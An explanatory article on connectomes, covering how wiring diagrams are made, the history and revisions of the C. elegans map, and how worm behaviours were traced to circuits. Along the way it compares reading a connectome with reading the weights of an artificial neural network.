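# Complete connectomes and how much wiring diagrams explain about behavior

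## What a wiring diagram of a nervous system records

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or at least in a whole brain, and the synapses that connect them. The first, published in 1986, covered the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimeter long and has 302 neurons. Researchers published whole-brain maps of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in 2023 and 2024, and a map of a complete male nervous system in 2026. Biologists can use these maps to ask how much of an animal's behavior follows from its wiring and how much depends on properties of the cells that no wiring diagram contains. A similar question arises in artificial intelligence, where engineers can read every connection strength in a trained network and still disagree about how well anyone understands it.

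### Neurons and their signals

A neuron is a cell specialized for passing signals to other cells. It receives signals through branching fibers called dendrites and sends them out along another fiber, the axon, which may also branch and run a long way. Sensory neurons respond to light, touch or chemicals, motor neurons make muscles contract, and interneurons carry signals between other neurons. A single neuron can connect with thousands of others (Jain and Lichtman, *From Pixels to Minds*, 2026).

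Most signals between neurons cross chemical synapses, where a narrow gap separates the two cells. When the sending neuron becomes active, small sacs called vesicles release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into the gap, which acts on receptor proteins in the receiving neuron's membrane. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to become active, and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. Neuroscientists call this property the sign of the connection. It depends on the receptor as well as the transmitter, so the same chemical can excite one cell and inhibit another. Two neurons often meet at several synapses, and researchers commonly use the number of synapses as a proxy for the connection's strength.

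A gap junction is a direct electrical contact between two cells. Protein channels connect the insides of the two cells, and current flows through them according to the difference in voltage. Neither cell has to release a transmitter, and in many gap junctions the current can flow either way.

Neuromodulators, such as serotonin, dopamine and the many neuropeptides, act more slowly and more widely. They change how readily a neuron responds or how strongly a synapse acts, for seconds or for hours. Many also diffuse to cells that have no synapse with the releasing neuron, which is called extrasynaptic signaling. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen (2021) describe an extreme case from the fly in *A connectome is not enough*. Only four neurons appear to make the peptide SIFamide, which plays a part in sleep and sexual behavior, yet receptors for it occur throughout the brain. A complete list of those four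 neurons' synapses would miss much of their influence.

### From tissue to map

The gap at a synapse is about 20 nanometers wide. Light microscopes normally cannot resolve anything smaller than about 250 nanometers, according to The Scientist, so makers of connectomes have mostly used electron microscopes, which form images with electrons instead of light.

Researchers first fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure and stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium to make the cell membranes stand out. Then they have to slice it, because a fiber is easy to confuse with the fibers just above and below it. Some laboratories cut all the sections first, each about a thousandth of the thickness of a hair, collect them on a flexible tape and image them one after another. Others scan the exposed face of a block of tissue, shave off the top layer and scan again. Both methods produce a very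 large stack of images. Jain and Lichtman put the data for one cubic millimeter of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain, at 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

In any single picture, a neuron is one outline among many. To trace it, someone must decide which outline in the next picture belongs to the same cell, and repeat this through the whole stack. Losing one section can ruin the work, because fibers that passed through it may be impossible to match up on the other side. A technician named Eileen Southgate traced the worm's neurons by hand. She printed the micrographs on large sheets of paper, laid transparent plastic over them and marked every neuron and synapse in colored pen. The project took 15 years, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome*.

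Software now does most of the reconstruction. One program aligns neighboring sections, and another divides the volume into separate cells, a step called segmentation. Typical segmentation mistakes are fusing two neurons into one and detaching a branch from its neuron, so people proofread the draft. When researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia mapped roughly 25,000 neurons in the central part of the fly's brain, proofreading took two years and an estimated 50 person-years of work.

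Synapses have to be found separately. Eyewire, a project that has enlisted volunteers to trace neurons, describes a chemical synapse in well-stained tissue as a very dark smudge between two neurons, next to a cluster of vesicles. The vesicles are on the sending side, so the image also shows the signal's direction. Another program labels the smudges throughout the volume and estimates their size, which gives a rough hint of each synapse's strength.

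A connectome is essentially a table in which each row is a sending neuron, each column is a receiving neuron, and each entry is the number of synapses from the first to the second. Most entries are zero, and these are useful because they show which connections are absent. Srinivas Turaga, who builds models of the fly's visual system at Janelia, told the Simons Foundation that ruling out connections is among the most powerful uses of a connectome, because a model must then leave them out.

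### What the images leave out

In Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Oliver Hobert, who studies the worm at Columbia University, compared a connectome to a road map, which shows the routes cars can take but not when or where they are driving. The comparison holds for neural activity, which no image of dead tissue can contain. In other respects it slightly overstates what a connectome records, since a road map usually marks one-way streets and speed limits, and a connectome has only some of the equivalent information.

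Synapses that use different transmitters look nearly the same under the electron microscope, and for years researchers could not tell from the images whether a fly synapse was excitatory or inhibitory. Software can now detect differences too subtle for the eye and sort fly synapses by whether they use acetylcholine, GABA or glutamate. Knowing the transmitter usually allows a good guess at whether a synapse excites or inhibits, but the effect also depends on the receptors, which the images don't show.

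Scheffer and Meinertzhagen describe T5, a cell in the fly's visual system that responds to motion in one particular direction. To do this, T5 has to react differently to input at the tip and at the base of its dendrite. Its main input cells all appear to use the same transmitter, acetylcholine, so T5 most likely has different receptors at different points along the dendrite. A wiring diagram would not show this difference, because the synapses would look similar.

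Gap junctions show up poorly in the preparations that most fly laboratories use, and Scheffer and Meinertzhagen define a connectome by its chemical synapses alone. Neuromodulators are a worse problem, because no visible structure connects the cell that releases one to the distant cells that respond to it. *Beyond the connectome*, a 2012 review, calls wiring diagrams incomplete because modulators change which connections are working at a given time.

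A connectome also records only one animal at one moment. In the lamina, a part of the fly's visual system, the number of synapses rises and falls over the day. In the mushroom body, the fly's center for learning and memory, learning seems to change the strength of existing synapses without creating or removing any, so maps made before and after a lesson could list exactly the same connections. The wiring diagram leaves out the electrical properties of each neuron, the glial cells that surround neurons and absorb their transmitters, and the mechanics of the legs and wings that the motor neurons drive. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen count at least 15 areas that biologists would still need to study after finishing the fly's connectome.

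Newer methods are closing some of these gaps. One embeds tissue in a gel and swells it until the synapses are visible under a light microscope. Researchers can then tag particular molecules in the same sample. Jain and Lichtman expect future maps to combine wiring with such molecular data. Existing maps of whole nervous systems are based mainly on electron micrographs.

### Weights in an artificial network

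An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of many small, similar steps. Its units have a loose resemblance to neurons. Each one takes in numbers, combines them and passes on a single number:

output = f(weights × inputs + bias)

Each input has a weight, a number that sets the strength and sign of that connection. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, then adds up the products and a fixed number called the bias. It then applies f to the sum, which in many networks turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and the bias is 1. The sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the output is 0. If the second weight were 1, the sum and the output would both be 5. The negative weight acts roughly like an inhibitory synapse.

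Units pass their outputs to further units, layer after layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions or trillions of them. Their values come from training, and nobody chooses them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), training starts from random numbers. The model predicts the next word in a text, an algorithm nudges the parameters to make the right answer a little more likely, and the process repeats trillions of times. The finished values are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can read them all exactly.

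### Prediction, explanation and control

Whether reading the file or the connectome amounts to understanding depends on what "understanding" means. People who argue about brains and AI use the word to mean prediction, explanation or control. Prediction is forecasting what a system will do, explanation is saying how it produces its behavior, and control is changing that behavior as intended.

A gardener can predict and influence how a plant grows without being able to explain it. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, used this example in Quanta Magazine to describe work in his field. A gardener knows that a tomato seed will grow into a tomato plant and can help it along with water and weeding, but may have no idea how the plant builds a fruit out of light, water and soil.

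Philosophers of science have long argued over how separate these abilities are. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, treated foreseeing and controlling events as the practical motive for science. In his best-known account of explanation, the deductive-nomological model, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and prior conditions. The same derivation made before the event would have been a prediction, so explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. Lancaster University's *Prediction and explanation* objects that scientists treat them as different activities in practice. The gardener example supports this objection, since the forecast about the seed is reliable and involves no account of how plants grow.

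Neuroscientists disagree about which ability to aim for. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen borrow a test from engineering, in which a person understands a system if they can predict, without running the experiment, what will happen when a given part is switched off or on. This demands much more than predicting an animal's ordinary behavior, because the predictions have to hold for altered brains. Jain and Lichtman, who also set a functional standard, would judge understanding by whether a model can simulate a circuit's activity, predict the effects of damage and generate realistic new wiring. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, treat prediction as only the first step. They want to simulate the worm so that they can then interpret its activity in terms such as memory, attention and decision-making.

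Artificial networks show most clearly why one would want that further step. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that engineers know every weight and operation in a trained image classifier and can calculate its response to any picture. But they knew of no one who could explain how it tells a cat from a dog without referring back to the weights. They thought the missing element was a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without losing. No one knows a comparably short set of rules for the board game Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that much of what a capable network or brain has learned may have no short description, because the world it learned from has none. If so, some systems could be impossible to explain in the full sense even if their behavior can be predicted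 perfectly.

That suspicion remains open, but a field of AI research called mechanistic interpretability works on the assumption that it is wrong. The field tries to work out the algorithm that a trained network runs from its weights and internal activity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that most machine-learning researchers aim to predict, while interpretability researchers aim to explain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. Engineers may care more about control. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes measuring understanding by how much it improves the ability to repair systems or train new ones, and warns that finding a component that causes some behavior does not always give a reliable way to change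 it.

Some people are confident that humans can understand and direct an AI model because its developers can read every weight. Skeptics answer that the worm's wiring has been publicly available for forty years. Biologists have since added gene-expression profiles for all of its cells and recordings from across its nervous system, but The Transmitter reports that these datasets are still too small to build a model of the whole worm from the interactions of its neurons. Quanta Magazine compares an AI model's parameters and internal activity to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. The parallel between the worm and AI is loose, because a weight gives the exact sign and strength of a connection, neither of which can be read from a synapse in an electron micrograph.

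## Mapping the worm: the 1986 diagram and its later revisions

By the early 1960s Sydney Brenner, a South African-born biologist at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, had helped discover how genes carry information, and he wanted to apply the same genetic methods to the nervous system. In June 1963 he wrote to the laboratory's director, Max Perutz, that biologists had no way to define the "unitary steps" of development or of what happens in a nervous system. He hoped to find those steps by genetic analysis, for which he needed to "tame a small metazoan organism", meaning a many-celled animal. *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration*, an article on worm genetics, quotes the letter.

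### Brenner's choice of animal

*The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes Brenner's search for a suitable animal. It had to suit genetic experiments, have some interesting behavior, and have a nervous system small enough to map down to the last synapse with an electron microscope, which images only a tiny area at a time. The fruit fly met the first two conditions, but its roughly 100,000 neurons were too many. Brenner searched the zoological literature for millimeter-sized candidates and collected some from local ponds. He gave them to Nichol Thomson, an experienced electron microscopist, who fixed and sliced each one to see whether its neurons' membranes and synapses were visible.

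*C. elegans* nearly failed the imaging test because Thomson's first specimen happened to be a dauer larva, a form the worm adopts to survive hard conditions, which has an impenetrable cuticle. Brenner asked him to try again, and an adult gave a clear image. The worm had around 300 neurons and the same set of cells in every individual. It completed its life cycle in three and a half days and could live on a flat dish of agar, where anyone with a low-power microscope could watch it.

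Brenner did not expect a wiring diagram to explain behavior by itself. In a 1973 article he called behavior "very remote from the elementary actions of genes". He planned to use the diagram to split the problem of how genes affect behavior into two easier questions: how genes specify the structure of a nervous system, and how that structure produces behavior. He would isolate mutant worms that behaved abnormally, then look for what had changed in their nervous systems. For this he wanted to map every connection, partly so that he could reply "We know *all* the wires!" to any skeptic who proposed another wire that nobody had found.

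Results on the genetic question came early but took a long time to interpret. Thomson sectioned about 30 kinds of uncoordinated mutants, and the group found clear defects in the growth or wiring of motor neurons for five of the genes. Worms with a mutation in one of these genes, *unc-4*, swim forward normally but curl up instead of backing away when touched on the head. John White, who led the reconstruction work, found that the mutants' motor neurons had the normal shape and position but the wrong inputs. On the worm's underside, motor neurons for backward movement received signals from the interneurons that drive forward movement. White's group published this in 1992, after David Miller had shown that *unc-4* makes a protein that regulates other genes. Brenner had also expected to find many genes for molecular labels that let neurons recognize their proper partners. Deliberate searches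 have found only a few, and Emmons considers the shortage unexplained.

### Tracing 8,000 prints

For *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986), White, Southgate and colleagues fixed their worms in osmium tetroxide alone. This preserved fine structure less well than the usual two-step treatment but gave sharper cell membranes, which mattered more for tracing. They cut each worm in half, embedded the halves in resin and sliced them crosswise with a diamond knife into sections about 50 nanometers thick. They photographed every section where nerve fibers were densely packed, and usually every third section elsewhere, producing about 8,000 prints in total.

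Brenner had hired White in 1969 to trace the neurons by computer. The machine filled a room and had 64 kilobytes of memory. White built a working system on it, but it was never good enough for the whole job, so he and Southgate did most of the tracing by hand. Transparent overlays worked poorly because the available pencils and felt-tip pens were too thick for the smallest fibers and came in too few colors. Fine drafting pens with erasable ink solved the problem by letting them write a colored number on each fiber, directly on the print, and carry it from one print to the next. If two numbered fibers merged at a branch point, Southgate and White erased one set of numbers and wrote in the other.

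They then followed every fiber through the stack a second time and listed its synapses. Each synapse should therefore have appeared twice, once in the sender's list and once in the receiver's, and they re-examined any that appeared only once.

The most common mistake was to swap two labels while following a long, featureless bundle. Fibers that ran nearly parallel to the cut were also hard to trace because their membranes blurred. According to *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs*, many of the worm's fibers are only about 50 nanometers across, no more than the thickness of one section. White and colleagues looked for errors wherever the anatomy seemed improbable, such as where a fiber joined two cell bodies or none, or where the left side did not match the right. They were more likely to miss a mistake that left the wiring looking regular. Even so, when biologists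 later learned to make neurons glow in living worms, they found only one error in the traced paths, according to Emmons. The lists of synapses have needed far more correction.

The finished diagram was of the hermaphrodite, which is in effect a female that also makes sperm. The worm's only other sex is male. White and colleagues sorted the hermaphrodite's 302 neurons into 118 classes, putting neurons in the same class if they differed only in position. Classes ranged from one to 13 members. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, which are the synapses from motor neurons onto muscle. Most neurons were simple, with one or two unbranched fibers that make synapses on their neighbors as they run past. A connected pair typically shared about five synapses, and no pair shared more than 19.

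### What "complete" meant

The map combined reconstructions from several worms. An old hermaphrodite, labeled N2U, provided the front half of the body, including the nerve ring, a dense loop of fibers around the throat that is the nearest thing the worm has to a brain. Another series of sections covered the tail. The group had not reconstructed the stretch between the two in any hermaphrodite, so they filled it in from a male. They argued that, apart from one class found only in hermaphrodites, the motor neurons there connected in essentially the same way as their counterparts farther forward in the hermaphrodite. They also had no reason to expect sex differences in the few other neurons involved. They checked the nerve ring against a second reconstruction, from a last-stage larva. The pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, has its own small nervous system, which Thomson and Donna Albertson had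 described separately in 1976.

The 1986 diagram was complete in the sense that it accounted for every neuron, but White and colleagues said only that they had described most of the synapses that could be identified by their shape in a typical animal. This typical animal was a composite, combined from more than one worm.

Many of the recorded synapses were also ambiguous. In *C. elegans*, the receiving side of a chemical synapse usually has no visible mark. The dark patch on the sending side often faces two neighboring fibers, and sometimes three. White and colleagues could not tell whether all of these neighbors had receptors for the transmitter or some merely happened to be there. They leaned toward the first view because the same pairs of neighbors repeatedly appeared together. They also found sending sites with no obvious receiver, or with only a skin cell opposite. One class of interneuron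 had six such sites along the nerve cord.

The diagram didn't show whether each synapse was excitatory or inhibitory, and the number of synapses was the only clue to a connection's strength. For some motor neurons, White and colleagues inferred the sign from *Ascaris*, a parasitic worm 10 centimeters long with remarkably similar motor neurons. Its cells are large enough for electrodes, and physiologists had already shown which classes excite muscle and which inhibit it. Brenner may have been right to be confident that there were no other wires, but his co-authors expected some signals to travel by peptides released away from any visible synapse, or by electrical leakage between fibers that run side by side for long distances.

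### Corrections, and a map of the male

Twenty-five years later, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, judged the published diagrams to be inaccurate, incomplete and internally inconsistent. The largest gap was in the ventral cord, the main nerve bundle along the worm's underside. Researchers who had earlier tried to assemble the whole network filled this gap by assuming that the traced neurons were representative of the untraced ones.

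Varshney and colleagues returned to the original data, added other published and unpublished corrections, and made new reconstructions from electron micrographs. They then required every synapse listed from neuron A to neuron B to appear in B's entry as arriving from A, and every gap junction to appear in the entries of both neurons. These rules catch clerical errors but can't reveal synapses that nobody saw. To estimate how many of those remained, the team used an antibody that stains synapses. The staining showed that the map still lacked some synapses in the long nerve cords where the original group had photographed only scattered sections. Many gap junctions were probably missing too. The new map left out the pharynx, and part of the hermaphrodite's body still came from the same male.

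Albertson began tracing the neurons of the male worm's tail in the 1970s, and Emmons's laboratory finished in 2012 by scanning Thomson's micrographs and marking them up on a computer. This took two years once the software was ready. The software also measured the size of each connection, as a second proxy for its strength. The circuits for mating nearly doubled the number of synapses in the nervous system.

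Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-Animal Connectomes of Both Caenorhabditis elegans Sexes*, extended the work to the entire adult body of each sex, including chemical synapses, gap junctions and the connections to individual muscles. For the hermaphrodite's head they re-annotated N2U, the worm that White's group had used. Much of the worm's published wiring comes from a handful of animals sliced decades ago, and two teams can read the same pictures differently. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, checked the new annotation and found several muscles mislabeled and two that had not been traced in the brain. For another muscle, the annotation listed only one of more than 50 synapses.

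### Eight worms with the same genes

None of these maps could show much about how worms differ, since each part of the body came from one or two animals. White and colleagues did notice some differences. One neuron's fiber ran around the left side of the nerve ring in one worm and around the right side in another, but had the same neighbors in both. A motor neuron in N2U lacked a branch that should have carried all of its synapses onto muscle. They thought this was a mistake in development, and suggested that such mistakes could cause differences in behavior that are not genetic.

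To compare whole brains, Witvliet and colleagues reconstructed the nerve ring and the adjoining ganglion in eight genetically identical hermaphrodites raised under the same conditions. The youngest had just hatched, five others were larvae of different ages up to about 27 hours, and two were young adults. Three people independently annotated the chemical synapses in each brain, and a synapse counted only if at least two had marked it.

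The brain's basic layout hardly changed with age. Its fibers grew about fivefold in length while keeping their shapes and most of their neighbors, and the number of synapses rose from about 1,300 to about 8,000. New synapses appeared mostly where two cells were already touching. But worms varied a good deal in which touching cells were connected.

To put a number on this, the researchers defined a connection as a pair of cells joined by at least one chemical synapse. They found 3,113 different connections across the eight brains, although an average brain had only 1,292. They sorted them in several steps:

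1. They classed 1,647 connections as variable because these were weak, with no more than two synapses in two or more of the worms, and did not match on the left and right sides.
2. They pooled the rest into left-right pairs and tested whether each pair grew stronger or weaker with age relative to the others. Pairs with a significant trend and at least a fivefold change counted as developmental changes, which worms share.
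3. Of the remaining pairs, they called those present in at least seven of the eight worms stable and the others variable.

In the adult brain, about 43% of connections were variable by this measure, another 43% were stable, and 14% changed during development. The variable connections were mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses compared with 6.6 for stable ones, so they contained only about 16% of all synapses. The 43% figure counts a connection with one synapse the same as one with nineteen, while the 16% figure counts each synapse. Which figure matters depends on the question.

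When Witvliet and colleagues compared only adults, using their two and N2U, the variable share was about 50%. This does not suggest that mixing ages inflated the earlier result, or that variation disappears when the worm grows up. The comparison is weakened, however, because N2U was an older worm prepared by a different method.

The variable connections may be more than noise, although White and colleagues thought that the small single synapses missing in some worms were probably not very significant. Witvliet and colleagues tried to filter out the variable connections by setting a minimum number or size of synapses, but every cutoff also removed stable connections. The amount of variation also depended on the type of connection, so it did not look like random error spread evenly over the brain. Connections from motor neurons to muscles varied least, and the outputs of neurons that release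 neuromodulators varied most, perhaps because a chemical that spreads widely does not need a precisely placed synapse. Witvliet and colleagues expect the differences to affect behavior but did not test this, and a rare connection with one synapse may well do nothing.

### Reading the current maps

The published maps are a reliable guide to a particular living worm's neurons and most of its strong connections, but not to many of its weak ones. Witvliet and colleagues marked only some of the gap junctions in their 2021 maps and left them out of their analysis. Even when a map includes a gap junction, the images cannot show whether current passes equally well in both directions. Researchers still have to infer from other evidence whether a chemical synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. Varshney and colleagues needed this information to simulate the spread of activity, so they made what they called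 a rough guess from the neurotransmitter genes that each neuron expressed. Neuropeptide signaling needs a separate map.

A harder problem is that signals have too many possible routes through the worm's wiring. The diagram did suggest how some simple behaviors work, such as the worm's retreat from a light touch. But Emmons notes that in the nerve ring, which governs most of what the worm does, a signal could get from any neuron to nearly any other in a few steps. The diagram does not show which route the worm uses when it turns toward food or stops to lay eggs. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) divided the newer maps into ten communities of closely connected cells and matched them to broad categories of behavior. He used the wiring to propose functions for neurons that no one had studied, but the functions of many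 neurons were still unknown.

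## How worm behaviors were traced to circuits after 1986

Biologists began using the worm's wiring before White and colleagues published the full diagram. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1985), Martin Chalfie, John Sulston and colleagues worked out how a worm backs away from a light touch on the head and speeds forward after a touch on the tail. They had access to the reconstructions because White, Southgate, Thomson and Brenner were among the co-authors. The team picked candidate neurons from the diagram and then killed them, a method that became standard for studying the worm's behavior.

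### Killing chosen neurons

In laser ablation, an experimenter kills a chosen cell in a young worm by firing a fine laser beam at it through a microscope lens. Since all worms share one set of cells, the experimenter can find the same neuron in each animal. Sometimes experimenters kill a precursor cell, and the worm grows up without any of the neurons that cell would have produced. For comparison, they use mock-ablated worms, which go through the same handling without the laser. To test touch, they stroke the worm with an eyebrow hair and watch which way it moves.

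Ablating a neuron shows whether a behavior depends on it, but not which of its connections mattered, because ablation removes all of them at once, along with any chemicals the cell releases. A negative result is also hard to interpret, since another neuron may have compensated for the missing one or the experimenter may have tested the wrong behavior.

### The touch circuit

Six neurons detect light touch along the body. The ALM pair and the single neuron AVM cover the front, and the PLM pair and the single neuron PVM cover the back. Chalfie and Sulston had already identified these cells by their unusual internal structure and by the effects of killing them. Without ALM and AVM, a worm no longer backs away from a touch near the head, and without PLM it ignores one on the tail. PVM also responds to touch, but according to the review *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, it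 is not needed for the escape response and cannot trigger it alone.

Researchers also ablated motor neurons, at the output end of the circuit. Worms without the DA neurons could no longer crawl backward, and those without the DB neurons could no longer crawl forward.

The wiring diagram was indispensable for studying interneurons, which have no sensory ending or muscle to indicate their function and come in dozens of classes in the worm. By following the synapses from the touch cells to the motor neurons, Chalfie and colleagues narrowed the candidates to five pairs of interneurons, few enough to test by killing them with a laser. Killing the pair called PVC removed the response to tail touch. The reversal after a head touch depended on AVD in young worms, and a second route through AVB develops as the worm matures. Worms without AVA or AVB moved in an uncoordinated way even when untouched,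 so these cells must serve crawling in general.

The finished circuit had six touch cells, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons. It looks simple partly because it leaves out most of the touch cells' connections. Synapse counts alone would have been a poor guide to this circuit. PLM makes 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons, yet the tail response needs only one class, PVC, which PLM contacts through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. At the front, the essential link from the touch cells to AVD consists of two gap junctions out of 58 synapses.

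Newer maps show a similar pattern. Emmons measured each connection by the number of tissue sections that its synapses span. Only 11% of the touch cells' gap junction output and 32% of their chemical output went to the command interneurons AVA, AVB, AVD and PVC. The remaining synapses may well have other uses. For example, touch can also stop the worm's feeding movements, and the touch cells have strong gap junctions with the two BDU neurons, which connect to a neuron that controls egg laying.

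Later methods have supported the 1985 circuit. *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* describes worms whose touch cells contained a light-sensitive protein. Light on the front of the body made these worms reverse without being touched, and the reversal weakened when a second color of light silenced the command interneurons. The silencing protein was also present in several other kinds of neurons, so this evidence is less specific than an ablation. *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* reports that worms respond to tail touch only if the gene *cfi-1* is active in PVC. The response does not require the gene in motor neurons.

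### Taste and smell

Electron micrographs showed that a set of sensory neurons in the head have endings that reach the outside through small openings. This made them obvious candidates for taste and smell, but the images did not show which chemicals each neuron detects.

In *Chemosensory neurons with overlapping functions direct chemotaxis to multiple chemicals in C. elegans* (1991), Cornelia Bargmann and Robert Horvitz used ablation to identify the neurons that guide worms toward chemicals. They killed the neurons singly and in combinations, then tested whether the worms still crawled toward salts, biotin and other attractants. Losing one pair, ASE, severely weakened the response to most of them. The remaining attraction depended on three other pairs, ADF, ASG and ASI. Killing only one of those three pairs would have made it seem to do very little.

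Biologists have since matched many of these neurons to chemicals. According to the summary in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026), AWA and AWC detect attractive odors, ASE detects salts and amino acids, and ASH, ADF and ASK respond to repellents. But ADF and ASK helped attract worms in the 1991 experiments, so a neuron does not always have one fixed role.

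A neuron's receptor proteins determine which chemicals activate it. Emmons cites 1,280 probable genes for chemical receptors, far more than the number of chemical-sensing neurons in the worm. In 1997, Emily Troemel, Bruce Kimmel and Bargmann showed that the neuron's place in the circuit determines whether the worm approaches a chemical or retreats from it. Worms normally approach diacetyl, a chemical that smells of butter, because their AWA neurons have a receptor for it. The researchers engineered worms to have that receptor in the AWB neurons, which trigger avoidance, instead of in AWA. These worms moved away from diacetyl.

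### Searching for food

A crawling worm mostly moves forward but occasionally reverses or makes an omega turn, in which it bends so deeply that its body looks like the Greek letter Ω. It can find its way to a smell by turning at the right times. It can also steer more gradually, by comparing the concentration of a chemical from one swing of its head to the next and curving toward the better side.

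In *A circuit for navigation in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2005), Jesse Gray, Joseph Hill and Bargmann studied worms that had just lost their food. They used the wiring diagram to trace paths from the sensory neurons in the head through a few interneurons to the motor neurons, then killed cells along these paths and counted the turns. For the first few minutes, a normal worm searches nearby, with frequent reversals and omega turns. This local search depended on the sensory neurons AWC and ASK and the interneuron AIB. Over the next half hour, the worm turns less and travels farther away, a change that depended on the sensory neuron ASI and the interneuron AIY. Among the motor neurons, SMD helped make the omega turns deep, and RIV gave them their usual bias toward the worm's underside.

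These results raised the question of whether AWC excites or inhibits each of its target neurons, which the wiring diagram does not show. AWC makes synapses onto both AIB, which promotes turning, and AIY, which suppresses it. If AWC excited both, it would promote and suppress turning at the same time.

Sreekanth Chalasani and colleagues resolved this in *Dissecting a circuit for olfactory behaviour in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2007). They used calcium imaging, which records a neuron's activity through a protein that brightens as calcium rises in the cell, and compared normal worms with mutants that lacked particular receptors. They found that AWC is active when an odor disappears and releases the transmitter glutamate onto both AIB and AIY. Glutamate excites AIB through one receptor and inhibits AIY through another, a channel that lets in chloride ions. So when the smell of food fades, AWC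 switches AIB on and AIY off, and the worm turns. When the smell returns, AWC goes quiet and these effects reverse.

Many simulations of the worm would get the sign of one of these two synapses wrong. Sar and colleagues note a common convention that treats the worm's 26 neurons using the transmitter GABA as inhibitory and its other neurons as excitatory. AWC uses glutamate, so this rule makes both of its connections excitatory. Newer studies predict the sign from the receptor genes that the receiving neuron expresses, which should help here, but Sar and colleagues say that direct electrical measurements are still lacking. A synapse's sign may also change. *Plasticity in gustatory and nociceptive neurons controls decision making in C. elegans* raises the possibility that ASER, the right-hand neuron of the ASE pair, reverses the sign of one of its synapses depending on whether the worm is fed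 or starved.

Modelers have tried to estimate unknown properties of worm circuits by fitting simulations to behavior. *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior* modeled a small circuit for steering toward salt, taken from the connectome, that runs from sensory neurons to motor neurons in the neck. The strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells were unknown, so a computer searched for values that made a simulated worm steer like a real one. Repeated searches found quite different sets of values that worked about equally well, so the wiring and the behavior together did not determine how the circuit operates. Choosing between the sets would take new experiments.

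A less detailed model made more definite predictions. *A stochastic neuronal model predicts random search behaviors at multiple spatial scales* simplified the connectome to two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, so that the worm switches at random between forward and backward movement. After fitting the model to precise measurements of crawling worms, the researchers could predict the effects of killing neurons and of some mutations. The wiring diagram contributed to this success, but the model also needed a great deal of behavioral data.

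Interneurons remain the hardest part of the circuits to understand. Kaplan, Nichols and Zimmer (2018), in *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans*, wrote that biologists understood selected sensory neurons well but were only beginning to understand how interneurons combine their signals. Recordings had shown that the activity of most interneurons closely tracks what the worm is doing at that moment. This includes some interneurons that receive input directly from sensory neurons, so it is hard to say where sensing ends and the command to move begins.

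### A hub for social behavior

Some wild strains of *C. elegans* feed in clumps, while the standard laboratory strain feeds alone. In 1998 Mario de Bono and Bargmann traced this difference to one gene, *npr-1*, which encodes a receptor for neuropeptides.

In *A hub-and-spoke circuit drives pheromone attraction and social behaviour in C. elegans* (2009), Evan Macosko and colleagues restored the gene to selected neurons in social worms to find where it acts. A pair of neurons called RMG turned out to be the most important. The wiring diagram suggested why so few cells could have such a large effect. Gap junctions connect RMG, like the hub of a wheel, to several kinds of sensory neurons, including some that detect oxygen and pheromones. Killing RMG stopped the worms from clumping. In solitary worms, the NPR-1 receptor keeps RMG quiet, while the sensory neurons can still act through their chemical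 synapses.

Researchers identified RMG through genetics and then used the wiring diagram to help explain the result, whereas in the touch and navigation studies they had started with the diagram to find candidate neurons. RMG's connections were published in 1986, but White and colleagues had classified it as a motor neuron because it synapses onto muscle. Emmons has since used RMG as a model for finding other hubs. He suggests that a neuron called RIG may be one, because it also has gap junctions with many sensory neurons, mostly different from those connected to RMG. As of 2024, nobody had studied what RIG does.

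### Calculating which neurons matter

The clearest prediction from the worm's wiring came from Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017), in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*. Simply looking for broken paths would not have worked, because the network is so dense that killing any one class of neurons still leaves a route from the touch cells to every muscle. Yan and colleagues calculated instead how many muscles the touch cells could control independently. They treated the nervous system as a set of linear equations:

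ẋ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

Here x lists the activity of every neuron and muscle, measured from its resting level, and ẋ is how fast each activity is changing. The matrix A records which cells connect to which, B marks the touch cells that receive the outside signal u, and C selects the muscles, whose states are y.

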